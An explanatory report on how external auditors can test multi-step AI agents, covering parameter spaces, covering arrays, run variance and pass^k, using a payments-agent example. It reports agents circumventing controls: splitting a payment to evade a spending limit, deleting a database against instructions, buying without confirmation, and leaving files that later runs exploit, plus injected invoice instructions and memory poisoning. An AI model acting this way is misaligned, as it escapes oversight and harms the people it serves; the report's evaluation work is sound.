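# Evaluating AI agents: why multi-step systems are hard to test and what external auditors can do

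## What is an AI agent, and what does an external auditor do?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or moving money, with little human direction between them. Most current agents rely on a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and software that connects it to outside tools. Evaluating an agent means finding out how well and how safely it does its work. This is harder than evaluating a chatbot because an agent changes its surroundings and then has to respond to those changes. External auditors are people or organisations outside the developer that examine a system and report a judgement on it. Customers, insurers and regulators can turn to them when they don't want to rely on the developer's own tests.

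### Model, harness and agent

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two parts. The *model* is the trained neural network. It takes in text and produces text, keeps no memory between calls, and cannot act by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model, which carries out the model's requests and manages the text it receives at each step. An *agent* is the two together, acting repeatedly on an environment. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same division and says that testing an agent always means testing the harness and model together.

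The two parts work in a loop. The harness gives the model the task description and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with plain text or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, so the model has the result of each action before it chooses the next. The loop ends when the model submits its answer or the time runs out. A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions, and the *transcript* is the written record of that sequence.

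A payments agent in the accounts department of a mid-sized company might receive a $4,200 invoice by email for servicing printers. The agent opens the message and the attachment, searches the supplier database and opens the supplier's record. The bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file, so the agent searches the mailbox for notice of a change. It finds the purchase order, compares the amounts, checks that nobody has already paid, and decides to pay. Then it submits a payment request, records the payment and replies to the supplier. The whole task takes about 20 steps, and in most of them the agent only reads information.

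Two safeguards check this agent's payments. A spending-limit check, a few lines of ordinary code, rejects any single payment above $10,000. A monitor, a second model with its own instructions, reviews each payment request and can hold it for a person to look at. The agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and time limit make up its *configuration*, and a test result applies only to the configuration tested.

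Not everyone would call this system an agent, and those who would might give different reasons. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the loose use of the word in computer science back to the 1970s and compares two current definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own process and choose its own tools. If a programmer had fixed all 20 steps of the payments job in code and used the model only to read the amount off the invoice, the program would arguably meet OpenAI's definition. It would fail Anthropic's because the code, not the model, would choose the steps.

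Experts have mostly declined to draw a line between AI agents and other AI systems. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) drew no such line in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described four properties that a system can have to varying degrees: the complexity of its goals, the complexity of its environment, independent planning, and direct action without a human in between. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarised a meeting of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and found no consensus on a definition. They also preferred a spectrum, and thought it more useful to ask what functions a system can perform and what weaknesses its deployment introduces. That seems right for an auditor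 most of the time, but the label matters when a contract or regulation places duties on "agents" without saying which systems it means.

### How testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot

Testing a chatbot can be as simple as asking it a question and marking the answer. Toner and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such tests, which score a model's output in isolation, were insufficient for agents. They warned that without test environments that include other systems, people would discover what agents do from their actions in the real world. At their workshop, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tries, the same agent had once got the book right but the branch wrong, and had once got both right. Agents have become far more capable since then, but the argument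 doesn't depend on them making simple mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests, likewise argues that evaluations of current systems should test the "agent-in-environment".

The payments agent shows why, because each of its actions changes what it sees next. Suppose that at step 5 it searches for Harlow Print and opens the record of Harlow Printing, a different company. Every later comparison then uses the wrong record, and the agent can carry out all fifteen remaining steps correctly and still pay the wrong firm. Anthropic describes such mistakes as propagating and compounding. If each step goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never notices an error, all 20 steps go right in about 82% of runs. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so this figure is only an illustration. Testers also cannot write all the inputs beforehand, as they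 can for a chatbot, because the input at step 12 of an agent's run depends on what happened in steps 1 to 11. This is one reason why the situations to cover multiply so quickly.

Some actions also cannot be undone. A wrong answer from a chatbot does harm only if somebody acts on it, but once the payments agent has sent $4,200 to a fraudster, the company may never recover the money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from real products. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Toner and colleagues suggested giving agents an undo function wherever possible and building agents that can recognise in advance which of their actions are irreversible. In the payments example, only a handful of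 steps alter anything outside the agent, so an auditor with limited time has good reason to start with those.

The steps an agent takes to reach a result also matter. Suppose an agent has to pay a $12,000 invoice, which is above the spending limit. It splits the invoice into two payments of $6,000, and both pass the check. The supplier has received the right amount and the ledger balances, so a test that checks only the final state records a success, even though the agent has bypassed a control that the company relied on.

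Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success" and tried to count it. They ran three 2025 models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench, a standard set of tasks in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. They had GPT-5 check the transcripts for six kinds of fault. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one fault. When Cao and colleagues disqualified those runs, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%.

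Those percentages cover more than rule-breaking, since the six faults also include telling a customer something false about the policy and leaving a question unanswered. In the airline tasks, actions that broke policy made up 24% to 35% of the faults, depending on the model. GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other models. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, which suggests that false alarms were rare but doesn't show how many faults the judge missed.

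Looking only at the result can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task, as the test was written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Anthropic considers this the better solution, though the airline might disagree. In a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators must examine the whole trajectory, not just the outcome. They add that agents produce so much transcript material that evaluators struggle to inspect it, and that the tools for inspecting it also need to be evaluated.

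### Capability, reliability and safety

A company considering the payments agent might ask about three things. *Capability* is whether the agent can process an invoice with an altered bank account at all. *Reliability* is whether it will do so again the next day, when the supplier database is slow or the email uses different wording. *Safety* concerns the harm that follows when the agent goes wrong.

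Rabanser and colleagues borrow their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds) and safety. Each can vary independently of capability. For example, two payments agents may each handle 95 invoices in 100 correctly, but one always fails on the five in foreign currency while the other fails on a different five every time. Staff can work around the first agent's failures by handling foreign-currency invoices themselves. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

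Rabanser and colleagues define "safety" narrowly, as a limit on how severe the consequences are when an agent breaks a constraint. To calculate the score, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. Suppose one payments agent commits a minor violation in 4 runs out of 100, perhaps by copying a reply to the wrong colleague, and another sends money to a stranger in 1 run out of 100. Both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the safety score also uses an average and has the same problem. They also leave out deliberate attacks, which an auditor has to consider for any system that moves money, since an invoice may come from a thief.

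### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observed that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. The terms are worth distinguishing because the activities support different conclusions.

*Evaluation* is measurement. A tester gives the payments agent 500 invoices and counts how many it handles correctly. The result is a success rate for those invoices and that configuration. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for failures. Testers write invoices with altered bank details, or with instructions to the agent buried in the small print, and keep trying until the agent pays one. A single such payment proves that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Bogen points out that red-teamers may have different aims. Discovering harms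 that nobody foresaw requires a broad group of testers who are free to choose their own methods. Trying to break one particular safeguard, such as the spending-limit check, requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol.

In this report, an *audit* is an outsider's judgement of whether a system meets a stated standard. The standard for the payments agent might be that it sends money only to bank accounts that an employee has confirmed. The auditor can use evaluations and red-teaming, as well as documents, logs and interviews. If an evaluation showed that the agent handled 98.6% of invoices correctly, the auditor would still need a standard to decide whether that was good enough.

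Published definitions of an audit differ in scope. *Audit Cards* (2025) defines an audit as a formalised process for evaluating an AI model, with benchmarks and red-teaming as its procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader definition, in which the auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and also assesses the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and treats the finding as if it applied to the whole. For example, the payments monitor might catch nearly every fraudulent request in a laboratory test, but that would give little protection if the staff who receive the held payments approve them all without reading them.

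### Who the external auditors are

Some external auditors are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are non-profits, and among the best known is METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Academic groups also do this work. Chen and colleagues, for example, belong to a Princeton group that has worked on agent evaluation for about three years. Commercial assessors sell evaluations as a service, and Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include an employee of the product-testing company UL Solutions, would like a market of for-profit and non-profit auditors. It is unsettled who would pay for this market, and Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain even the existing third-party evaluators.

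Much of what these bodies do is evaluation in the sense above and does not reach a verdict. The LessWrong forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* classes the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK institute as generating facts rather than analysing evidence. An outside body can do either job, but how well it does so depends on its independence and on how much of the system the developer lets it see.

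## How large is the space that a test of an agent would have to cover?

Before an auditor can run the payments agent even once, somebody has to settle which model it uses, what instructions it follows, which invoice arrives and what the supplier database contains. The combinations of everything that can vary make up the agent's *parameter space*. A parameter in this sense is any condition of a test, not one of the numerical weights inside the neural network. At least ten conditions matter for the payments agent:

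| What varies | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | This month's model or last month's | The developer |
| Instructions | How to treat a changed bank account | The developer, with additions by the customer |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent may edit supplier records | The customer, from what the developer offers |
| Memory | Notes from earlier invoices | Nobody directly, though the customer can erase it |
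| Time limit | Two minutes or twenty | The developer or the customer |
| Task | Pay an invoice or chase a refund | The customer's staff |
| Environment state | Contents and speed of the supplier database | The customer, in part |
| Users | How an employee words a request | Nobody |
| Other agents | A supplier's automated billing agent | Their owners |
| Attackers | A forged invoice | The thief |

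Even after a developer has thoroughly tested its own model and instructions, a customer can connect a tool that the developer never tried. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of customisation as one reason why the uses and risks of agents are so hard to foresee. Both developer and customer have little control over the last four rows of the table, and attackers choose the values in those rows deliberately. A thief looks for the combination that the agent handles worst, so its rarity among ordinary invoices offers little protection.

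### Counting the combinations

Suppose each of the ten conditions can take only four values. The supplier database, for instance, might be correct, out of date, slow or unavailable. There are then 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. An eleventh condition would multiply the total by four. If the company connects the payments agent to a purchasing agent with as many combinations, the two together have about 1.1 trillion. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes the same growth in a system where one model plans, another has access to information and both can use outside tools. It concludes that nobody can test such a system comprehensively.

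Those figures count only the conditions under which a run takes place. If the agent also has five plausible actions at each of its 20 steps, it can take 5^20 different sequences of actions, about 9.5 × 10^13. Trying them all at one per second would take about three million years. The tester also cannot work through a list of sequences, because the agent chooses its own actions. The tester can only set up the invoice, the database and the tools, and then observe what the agent does.

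The count overstates how varied ordinary use is, because an agent doesn't pick its actions evenly. Suppose the agent takes its usual action 90% of the time at every step, independently of the other steps. It then follows its usual sequence from start to finish in 12% of runs, and departs from it at no more than two steps in 68%. Only 3,121 sequences make up that 68%, so a tester could see most of the agent's everyday behaviour in a manageable number of runs. But the other 32% of runs are scattered over more than 95 trillion sequences, and one of them may well include a payment to a thief.

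The text that the agent reads varies even more. Reuel and colleagues considered strings of only 20 tokens, the word fragments into which a language model divides text. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, which allows about 10^94 such strings. They compare this with an estimate of 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Almost all of these strings are gibberish that no supplier would send, but an email with an invoice is hundreds of tokens long. Reuel and colleagues add that even a tester who could try every input would have trouble judging the outputs, since whether an output is harmful can depend on the context.

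### Equivalent and impossible combinations

Many combinations can't occur. If the customer hasn't given the agent access to the mailbox, it makes no difference whether the mailbox is full or empty. Similarly, the agent can't record a payment reference before it has one. Software testers write such rules as constraints and exclude the combinations that break them. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), constraints rule out two of the 36 combinations in a small example.

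Other combinations differ but lead to the same result. The payments agent has to look up the purchase order, search for notice of a changed account and check for earlier payments. It can do these in six sequences and should reach the same decision each time. An auditor who knew that the sequence never mattered would need to test only one of the six.

With ordinary software, a programmer can often tell which differences matter by reading the code. Nobody can yet do this by reading a language model's weights, and differences that look trivial sometimes matter. CeSIA reports that changes as small as adding a space, or labelling the options in a multiple-choice question with numbers instead of letters, could shift a model's accuracy by around five percentage points. That finding dates from 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive to such changes. But the three lookups give the model the same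 facts in six possible orders, and an auditor who treats those orders as equivalent is making an assumption about the model that only further tests could support.

### An experiment with 432 configurations

To measure how much such choices matter, Wiedmann and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks. It had to estimate the redshift of 20 galaxies from images (how much their light has stretched on its way to Earth) and answer 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. It also had to pick out promoters (the regions of DNA where cells start reading a gene) among 613 DNA sequences, and predict how 300 RNA molecules fold. Each task had a published specialist model that the agent could run by writing its own code.

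Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of the configuration, which they call axes. The agent's *information* had four levels, from the bare task to a full recipe for using the specialist model. For *reasoning*, the agent either wrote down no reasoning, wrote it and discarded it after each step, or kept it. *Verification* had four levels, set by how firmly the instructions told the agent to check its answer. The *budget* was 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and the *model* was one of three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These options combine into 432 configurations. The researchers ran each one five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

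On three of the tasks, the specialist did better than the general model working alone, and the score was the share of that gap the agent closed. In RNA folding, for example, the general model alone got a result of 0 and the specialist got 0.735, so an agent that got 0.628 closed 85% of the gap. About a fifth of all runs timed out and got no score.

The table gives each axis's effect size, which is the difference in average score between the axis's best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread among repeated runs of one configuration. A value of 1 means that going from the worst level to the best changes the score about as much as rerunning the same configuration typically does.

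| Axis | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

What the agent knew about the job mattered more than which model it used. Most other effects were small compared with the noise. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the rest came from changing it.

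The axes also affected one another. Raising the budget from 5 to 20 minutes raised the largest model's average score by 0.025 but lowered the smallest model's by 0.067. Part of that fall arose because weak runs that would otherwise have run out of time now finished and counted. When Wiedmann and colleagues compared only settings with at least three finished runs at every budget, the small model's loss disappeared. The largest interaction was between information and model, but information also changed the effect of the time limit. In redshift estimation, the limit made no difference when the agent had the full recipe, because every finished run then matched the specialist. Longer runs scored worse when the agent had only the bare task, but better when it also knew how to load and call the specialist without having the full recipe. An auditor could therefore treat the three time limits as equivalent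 for an agent with the full recipe but not for one with only the bare task, and Wiedmann and colleagues knew this only because they had run them all.

The main result was reversed on the astronomy questions. The general model alone got 97% right and the specialist 67%, so the agent should have ignored the specialist, but it used it in 99.8% of runs. The full recipe, which helped most on the other tasks, lowered accuracy from about 71% to 62%, presumably because it steered the agent more strongly towards the weaker model.

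Wiedmann and colleagues used a single model family in their main experiment and repeated the tests with two other models. Information again had the largest effect for Step-3.7-Flash, an open-weight model, but for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the time limit had the largest effect on all three tasks. A ranking of what matters for one model is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor should vary when testing another. These reruns, and others in which the agent had a tool for checking its answers, bring the total to 18,240 trajectories.

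The experiment is also very different from an audit of the payments agent. Its tasks measured performance, not harm, and involved no users or attackers. It did not vary memory or other agents. Five runs of a configuration would usually miss a dangerous action that happens once in a thousand runs. So the results are good evidence that settings interact, but they don't show which settings make an agent unsafe.

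The 8,640 runs of the study's main experiment cost about $2,000 at list prices, or 23 cents each. At that price, five runs of each of the payments agent's 1,048,576 combinations would cost $1.2 million, which a large company could afford. But assuming only four values per condition greatly simplified the problem. With eight values each, the cost would be about $1.2 billion.

### Covering every pair in a few tests

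An auditor could run fewer tests by starting from one standard combination and changing one condition at a time. For ten conditions with four values each, that takes 31 tests. This plan would miss any failure that needs two unusual values together, such as an altered bank account on a day when the supplier database is slow. It could also mislead. An auditor who varied the time limit only with Qwen's smallest model would probably have concluded that extra time does harm.

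Software engineers have a better method, called *combinatorial testing*. It rests on a *covering array*, a list of tests chosen so that every possible pair of values appears together in at least one of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, gives an example with four conditions that have two values each. Trying everything takes 16 tests, but five are enough to include every pair. Applied to the payments agent, the five tests might look like this:

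| Test | Model | Memory | Database | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Empty | Normal | Unchanged |
| 2 | Old | Full | Slow | Altered |
| 3 | New | Empty | Slow | Altered |
| 4 | New | Full | Normal | Altered |
| 5 | New | Full | Slow | Unchanged |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of values. For example, the slow database appears with the altered account in tests 2 and 3, and with the unchanged account in test 5.

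The saving grows with the number of conditions because each test covers many pairs at once. Ten conditions form 45 pairs. If each condition has four values, each pair has 16 possible settings, which makes 720 settings to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives an array of 24 tests that works for twelve four-valued conditions, and the array still works for ten if two conditions are dropped. At 23 cents a run, an auditor could run all 24 tests five times for about $28.

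An array can also cover every set of three values, or four, or more. Colbourn and colleagues list an array of 393 tests that covers all triples for ten conditions with six values each, so ten conditions with four values each need at most 393 tests and at least 64. For sets of four, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,713 tests for ten six-valued conditions, which is also an upper limit for ten four-valued ones. Adding conditions increases the number of tests more slowly than enlarging the sets does. According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t log n, where v is the number of values, t the size of the sets to cover and n the number of conditions. NIST has built test sets for more than 2,000 conditions.

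The method is useful only if failures depend on few conditions at once, and for conventional software they seem to. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions triggered most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six conditions. It therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason" and says they may not find every defect.

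### Does the method work for agents?

The studies behind NIST's rule covered conventional programs such as browsers, databases and the software in medical devices. A 2019 tutorial by SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, suggests why the rule holds for them. Branches, the "if" and "while" statements in a program's code, determine what it does next. In 7,685 such statements from aircraft software, the number of conditions per statement followed much the same pattern as the number of conditions behind failures in untested software. Most branches test only one or two conditions, so one or two conditions are usually enough to trigger a fault.

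That explanation applies well to the harness, which is ordinary code. If the spending-limit check fails for payments in yen when the database is slow, a covering array is a good way to find the fault. The explanation applies much less well to the model, which has no written branch for deciding whether an invoice looks genuine. The model processes the whole record of the run at once, and a decision could depend on a dozen details in that record. Perhaps most agent failures have simple causes, but we can't infer that from the evidence on conventional software.

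In their experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues found interactions between pairs of settings, which testing one setting at a time would miss. But their statistical analysis didn't test for interactions among more than two settings, so it can't show whether larger combinations matter. They also measured average scores, whereas an auditor is more worried about rare failures.

Long histories are also hard to cover. Suppose a thief emails the payments agent in March to announce a new bank account for Harlow Print, and the agent saves this in its memory. In April an invoice arrives with the same account number, and the agent finds its own note, takes it as confirmation and pays. Each condition is simple, but they have to occur in the right order, and a plain covering array specifies only which values occur together, not when. A tester can treat the reply to each tool call as a separate condition,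 which might be normal, slow, wrong or tampered with. For 13 such replies, Colbourn and colleagues have an array of 25 tests that includes every pair. But the agent may not make the thirteenth call, or may make it for a different purpose, and then some of the planned pairs never occur. Other failures build up gradually, as when an agent loses track of an instruction after reading forty emails. A tester who anticipates this can include the length of the history as another condition.

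Testers of conventional software can also check their list of conditions. NIST advises them to measure how many of the program's branches their tests have run. If an array leaves many branches unused, the testers have probably missed a condition or divided its values badly. A few researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called DeepCT, which records which combinations of artificial neurons the tests have activated and generates new inputs to reach the rest. According to the survey, this may take a great deal of computation for large models. An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read the replies couldn't use DeepCT.

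An agent's behavior is partly random, so it may handle a dangerous pair correctly once and fail on the next try. Each row of the array therefore needs several runs, and how many is a statistical question. Covering arrays are still a low-effort way to choose an agent's starting conditions, and better than changing one thing at a time. But an auditor who has run all 24 tests has no grounds to call them effectively exhaustive.

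An auditor can use the same mathematics to examine tests the developer has already run. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the possible pairs, triples and so on, even if nobody designed it to. A developer might have run the payments agent on 10,000 invoices without an altered bank account and a slow database ever occurring together, and counting the combinations covered would reveal the gap. NIST recommends this measure for autonomous systems and machine learning as well as for ordinary software.

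Summary scores can hide such gaps. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, measures coverage on five dimensions and combines them by taking the geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. One dimension is the share of the intended models that the testers have tried. A low score on one dimension lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, and a zero makes the whole score zero. But if the testers have tried only one of four models and score 100% on the other four dimensions, the overall score is still 76%. A high score also doesn't mean that anybody has tried each model with each tool.

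### Making the space smaller

The parties can also reduce what the auditor has to test, most simply by fixing the permitted use. The developer and customer of the payments agent might agree on one model version, one set of instructions, one list of tools and permissions, a memory that the harness erases after every invoice, a ten-minute time limit and a single task, paying invoices from existing suppliers. That fixes six of the ten conditions and leaves only the environment, users, other agents and attackers to vary. The number of combinations falls from 1,048,576 to 4^4, or 256, and an auditor could test all of them.

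This works because the auditor now answers a narrower question. The result stops applying if the developer replaces the model or an employee asks the agent to chase a refund, so somebody has to prevent these changes or at least notice them. Reuel and colleagues also observe that narrow systems have a much smaller attack surface, meaning fewer places where an attack could succeed, than general-purpose ones. But a fixed use doesn't restrict what a thief can write in an invoice. The 256 combinations contain only four kinds of attack, and real thieves will think of others, so a deliberate search for failures is also necessary.

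A second way is to sample from real use. An auditor could draw 500 invoices from the company's records of the past year and run the agent on those, so that common situations make up most of the test. This works well for assessing everyday reliability, and the auditor doesn't have to guess which values are realistic. But the sample will probably miss rare combinations. If one invoice in 10,000 has both an altered account and a missing purchase order, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including even one. Past records are also less useful when use changes. LogiGear Magazine describes how software that has run for months without trouble can suddenly fail when its use jumps, because new customers bring new combinations of values. The auditor can check which pairs of values are missing from the sample and write invoices that contain them.

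A third way is to limit what the agent can do. Suppose the company takes away the agent's permission to edit supplier records, and the bank rejects any payment to an account that an employee hasn't confirmed. If these and similar limits leave the agent with three plausible actions per step instead of five, the number of sequences falls from 95 trillion to about 3.5 billion, which is still too many to run. The greater benefit is that the auditor no longer needs to run them all for this particular harm, because the bank will refuse to pay an unconfirmed account whatever the agent has read or remembered in the first 19 steps. The auditor can concentrate on the bank's check and on who can change the list of confirmed accounts. The check is ordinary code, so NIST's evidence about failures does apply to it.

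Telling the agent not to pay unconfirmed accounts would be a much weaker safeguard. Instructions had little effect when Wiedmann and colleagues tried to make their agent check its work. The agent compared its answer with reference data in 19% of runs with no instruction to check, and in 22% with the strictest instruction. Giving it a tool that scored its answer roughly tripled the share, regardless of the instructions. This result concerns one kind of behaviour, and giving an agent a tool is different from taking a permission away, but it suggests that changes to the system can work where instructions have little effect.

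Tighter permissions make the agent less useful, since an employee now has to confirm every genuine change of account. They also protect only against harms that somebody anticipated when setting them. An agent that can send money only to confirmed suppliers can still pay the same invoice twice, or pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived.

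## Why do repeated tests disagree, and how many runs are enough?

Because an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, an auditor has to run each test more than once. The number of runs needed depends on what differs between them and on how rare a failure the auditor needs to rule out.

### What changes between two runs

An auditor can hold many of the differences still, but usually makes the test less like real use by doing so.

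| Source of disagreement | Can an auditor freeze it? | What freezing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Partly, with a setting | Customers may use a different setting |
| Rounding in the hardware | Only by controlling the servers | The test no longer matches the commercial service |
| Silent model updates | Yes, if the developer offers a fixed version | The result lapses when customers move to a new version |
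| Live websites | Yes, with saved copies | The agent can open only the pages somebody saved |
| Simulated users | Yes, with a script | A script can't answer an unexpected question |
| Errors by graders | Partly, with fixed rules | Fixed rules miss faults nobody foresaw |
| State left by an earlier run | Yes, with a reset | A reset hides failures that build up over several tasks |

For each new token, a language model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

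Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make an agent's results repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and agents still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. They attributed the remaining variation to rounding and server load. But developers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Those models ran at their default settings, so ordinary random choice may account for part of their variation.

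Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server may group its additions differently when handling more requests from other customers. The effect on a token's probability is tiny and matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But a run can contain thousands of tokens, and a single changed word can lead the payments agent to a different search and a different supplier record.

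A developer may also change a model without changing its name. An auditor who can't get a fixed version can run the same small set of tasks at the start and end of the audit and compare the results, although this will reveal only large changes. Saved web pages are better for comparing two versions of an agent, because both face the same conditions. But Rabanser and colleagues also want testers to repeat their tests as the world changes, because an agent's reliability can decline when databases move or formats change, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

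Simulated users are a compromise between a script and a real person. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a customer by following hidden instructions. In one task, the customer is in debt, writes very briefly, and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The customer's wording changes from run to run, but only one final state of the shop's database is correct. To check this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and looked for ambiguous instructions wherever the agent rarely or never succeeded. However, Tabassi and colleagues consider current simulations poor proxies for real people.

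Grader errors are harder to notice because some are the same every time. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, the agent can do the right thing in ten runs and fail all ten. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a task whose instructions don't specify where to save a file, although the grader looks for it in one place. The result depends on whether the agent guesses correctly. Repeating such a test will not expose the mistake, so somebody has to read the transcripts of failed runs.

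### Effects that outlast a run

Suppose the payments agent submits a payment at the end of a run, and the bank processes it overnight. A grader who checks the account immediately will record a failure, but one who checks the next morning will record a success. If the next run uses the same account, it will start with a lower balance.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) separates these two problems. A result has *outcome finality* when nothing that happens later can change it. Two runs have *cross-unit separation* when one can't alter the other's conditions or result. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. For example, waiting until morning settles whether the payment went through, but the next run still starts with a smaller balance.

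Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated this by replaying a fixed list of tool calls without any AI model. One call sent a value to a service, which stored it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 50 trials at each delay. When they scored each trial as soon as the calls ended, 50 of the 200 trials counted as successes, all at zero delay. When they waited for the service to finish, all 200 did. In another test, pairs of runs shared the service, and the first run's delayed value overwrote the second's starting value in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run its own storage, or resetting the service and checking that the reset had worked, reduced this to zero. The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the experiment shows how the errors arise but not how common they are in real tests.

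They also read the public documentation of ten well-known agent tests, including τ-bench. Eight state clearly what they reset or deliberately keep between runs. Six don't state what happens to unfinished operations before scoring, and only three give explicit evidence that their runs are separate. One person classified the documentation, and the testers may take unpublished precautions. But leaks between runs do occur. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an August 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described an agent that left instructions and files behind during cyber tests. Agents in later runs found and used them.

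The proposed remedy is a list of everything that may still matter when a run stops, such as pending payments, running programs and new login credentials. For each item, the tester either waits for it to finish, cancels it and confirms the cancellation, or reports the result as unresolved. An auditor could ask a developer for such a list, since an ordinary transcript may show that the agent requested a payment but not whether it went through.

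A full reset isn't always right. If the tester erases the agent's memory after each invoice, a thief who announces a false bank account a month before sending the invoice can never succeed in the test. For an agent with a lasting memory, Casheekar and Tangirala would treat the whole series of tasks as one unit. The auditor then has to repeat the whole series, and 100 invoices in sequence count as one observation instead of 100.

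### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, *pass@k*, is the probability of at least one success in k runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, then for eight runs

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 43%, and pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 ≈ 99.999999%.

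Pass@k suits a programmer who can check several attempts and keep one that works. The payments company can't do that, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person, so pass^k is the better measure of whether it can rely on the agent. When an auditor wants to know whether an agent could help a criminal break into a computer, pass@k is more relevant, because the criminal can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

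To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

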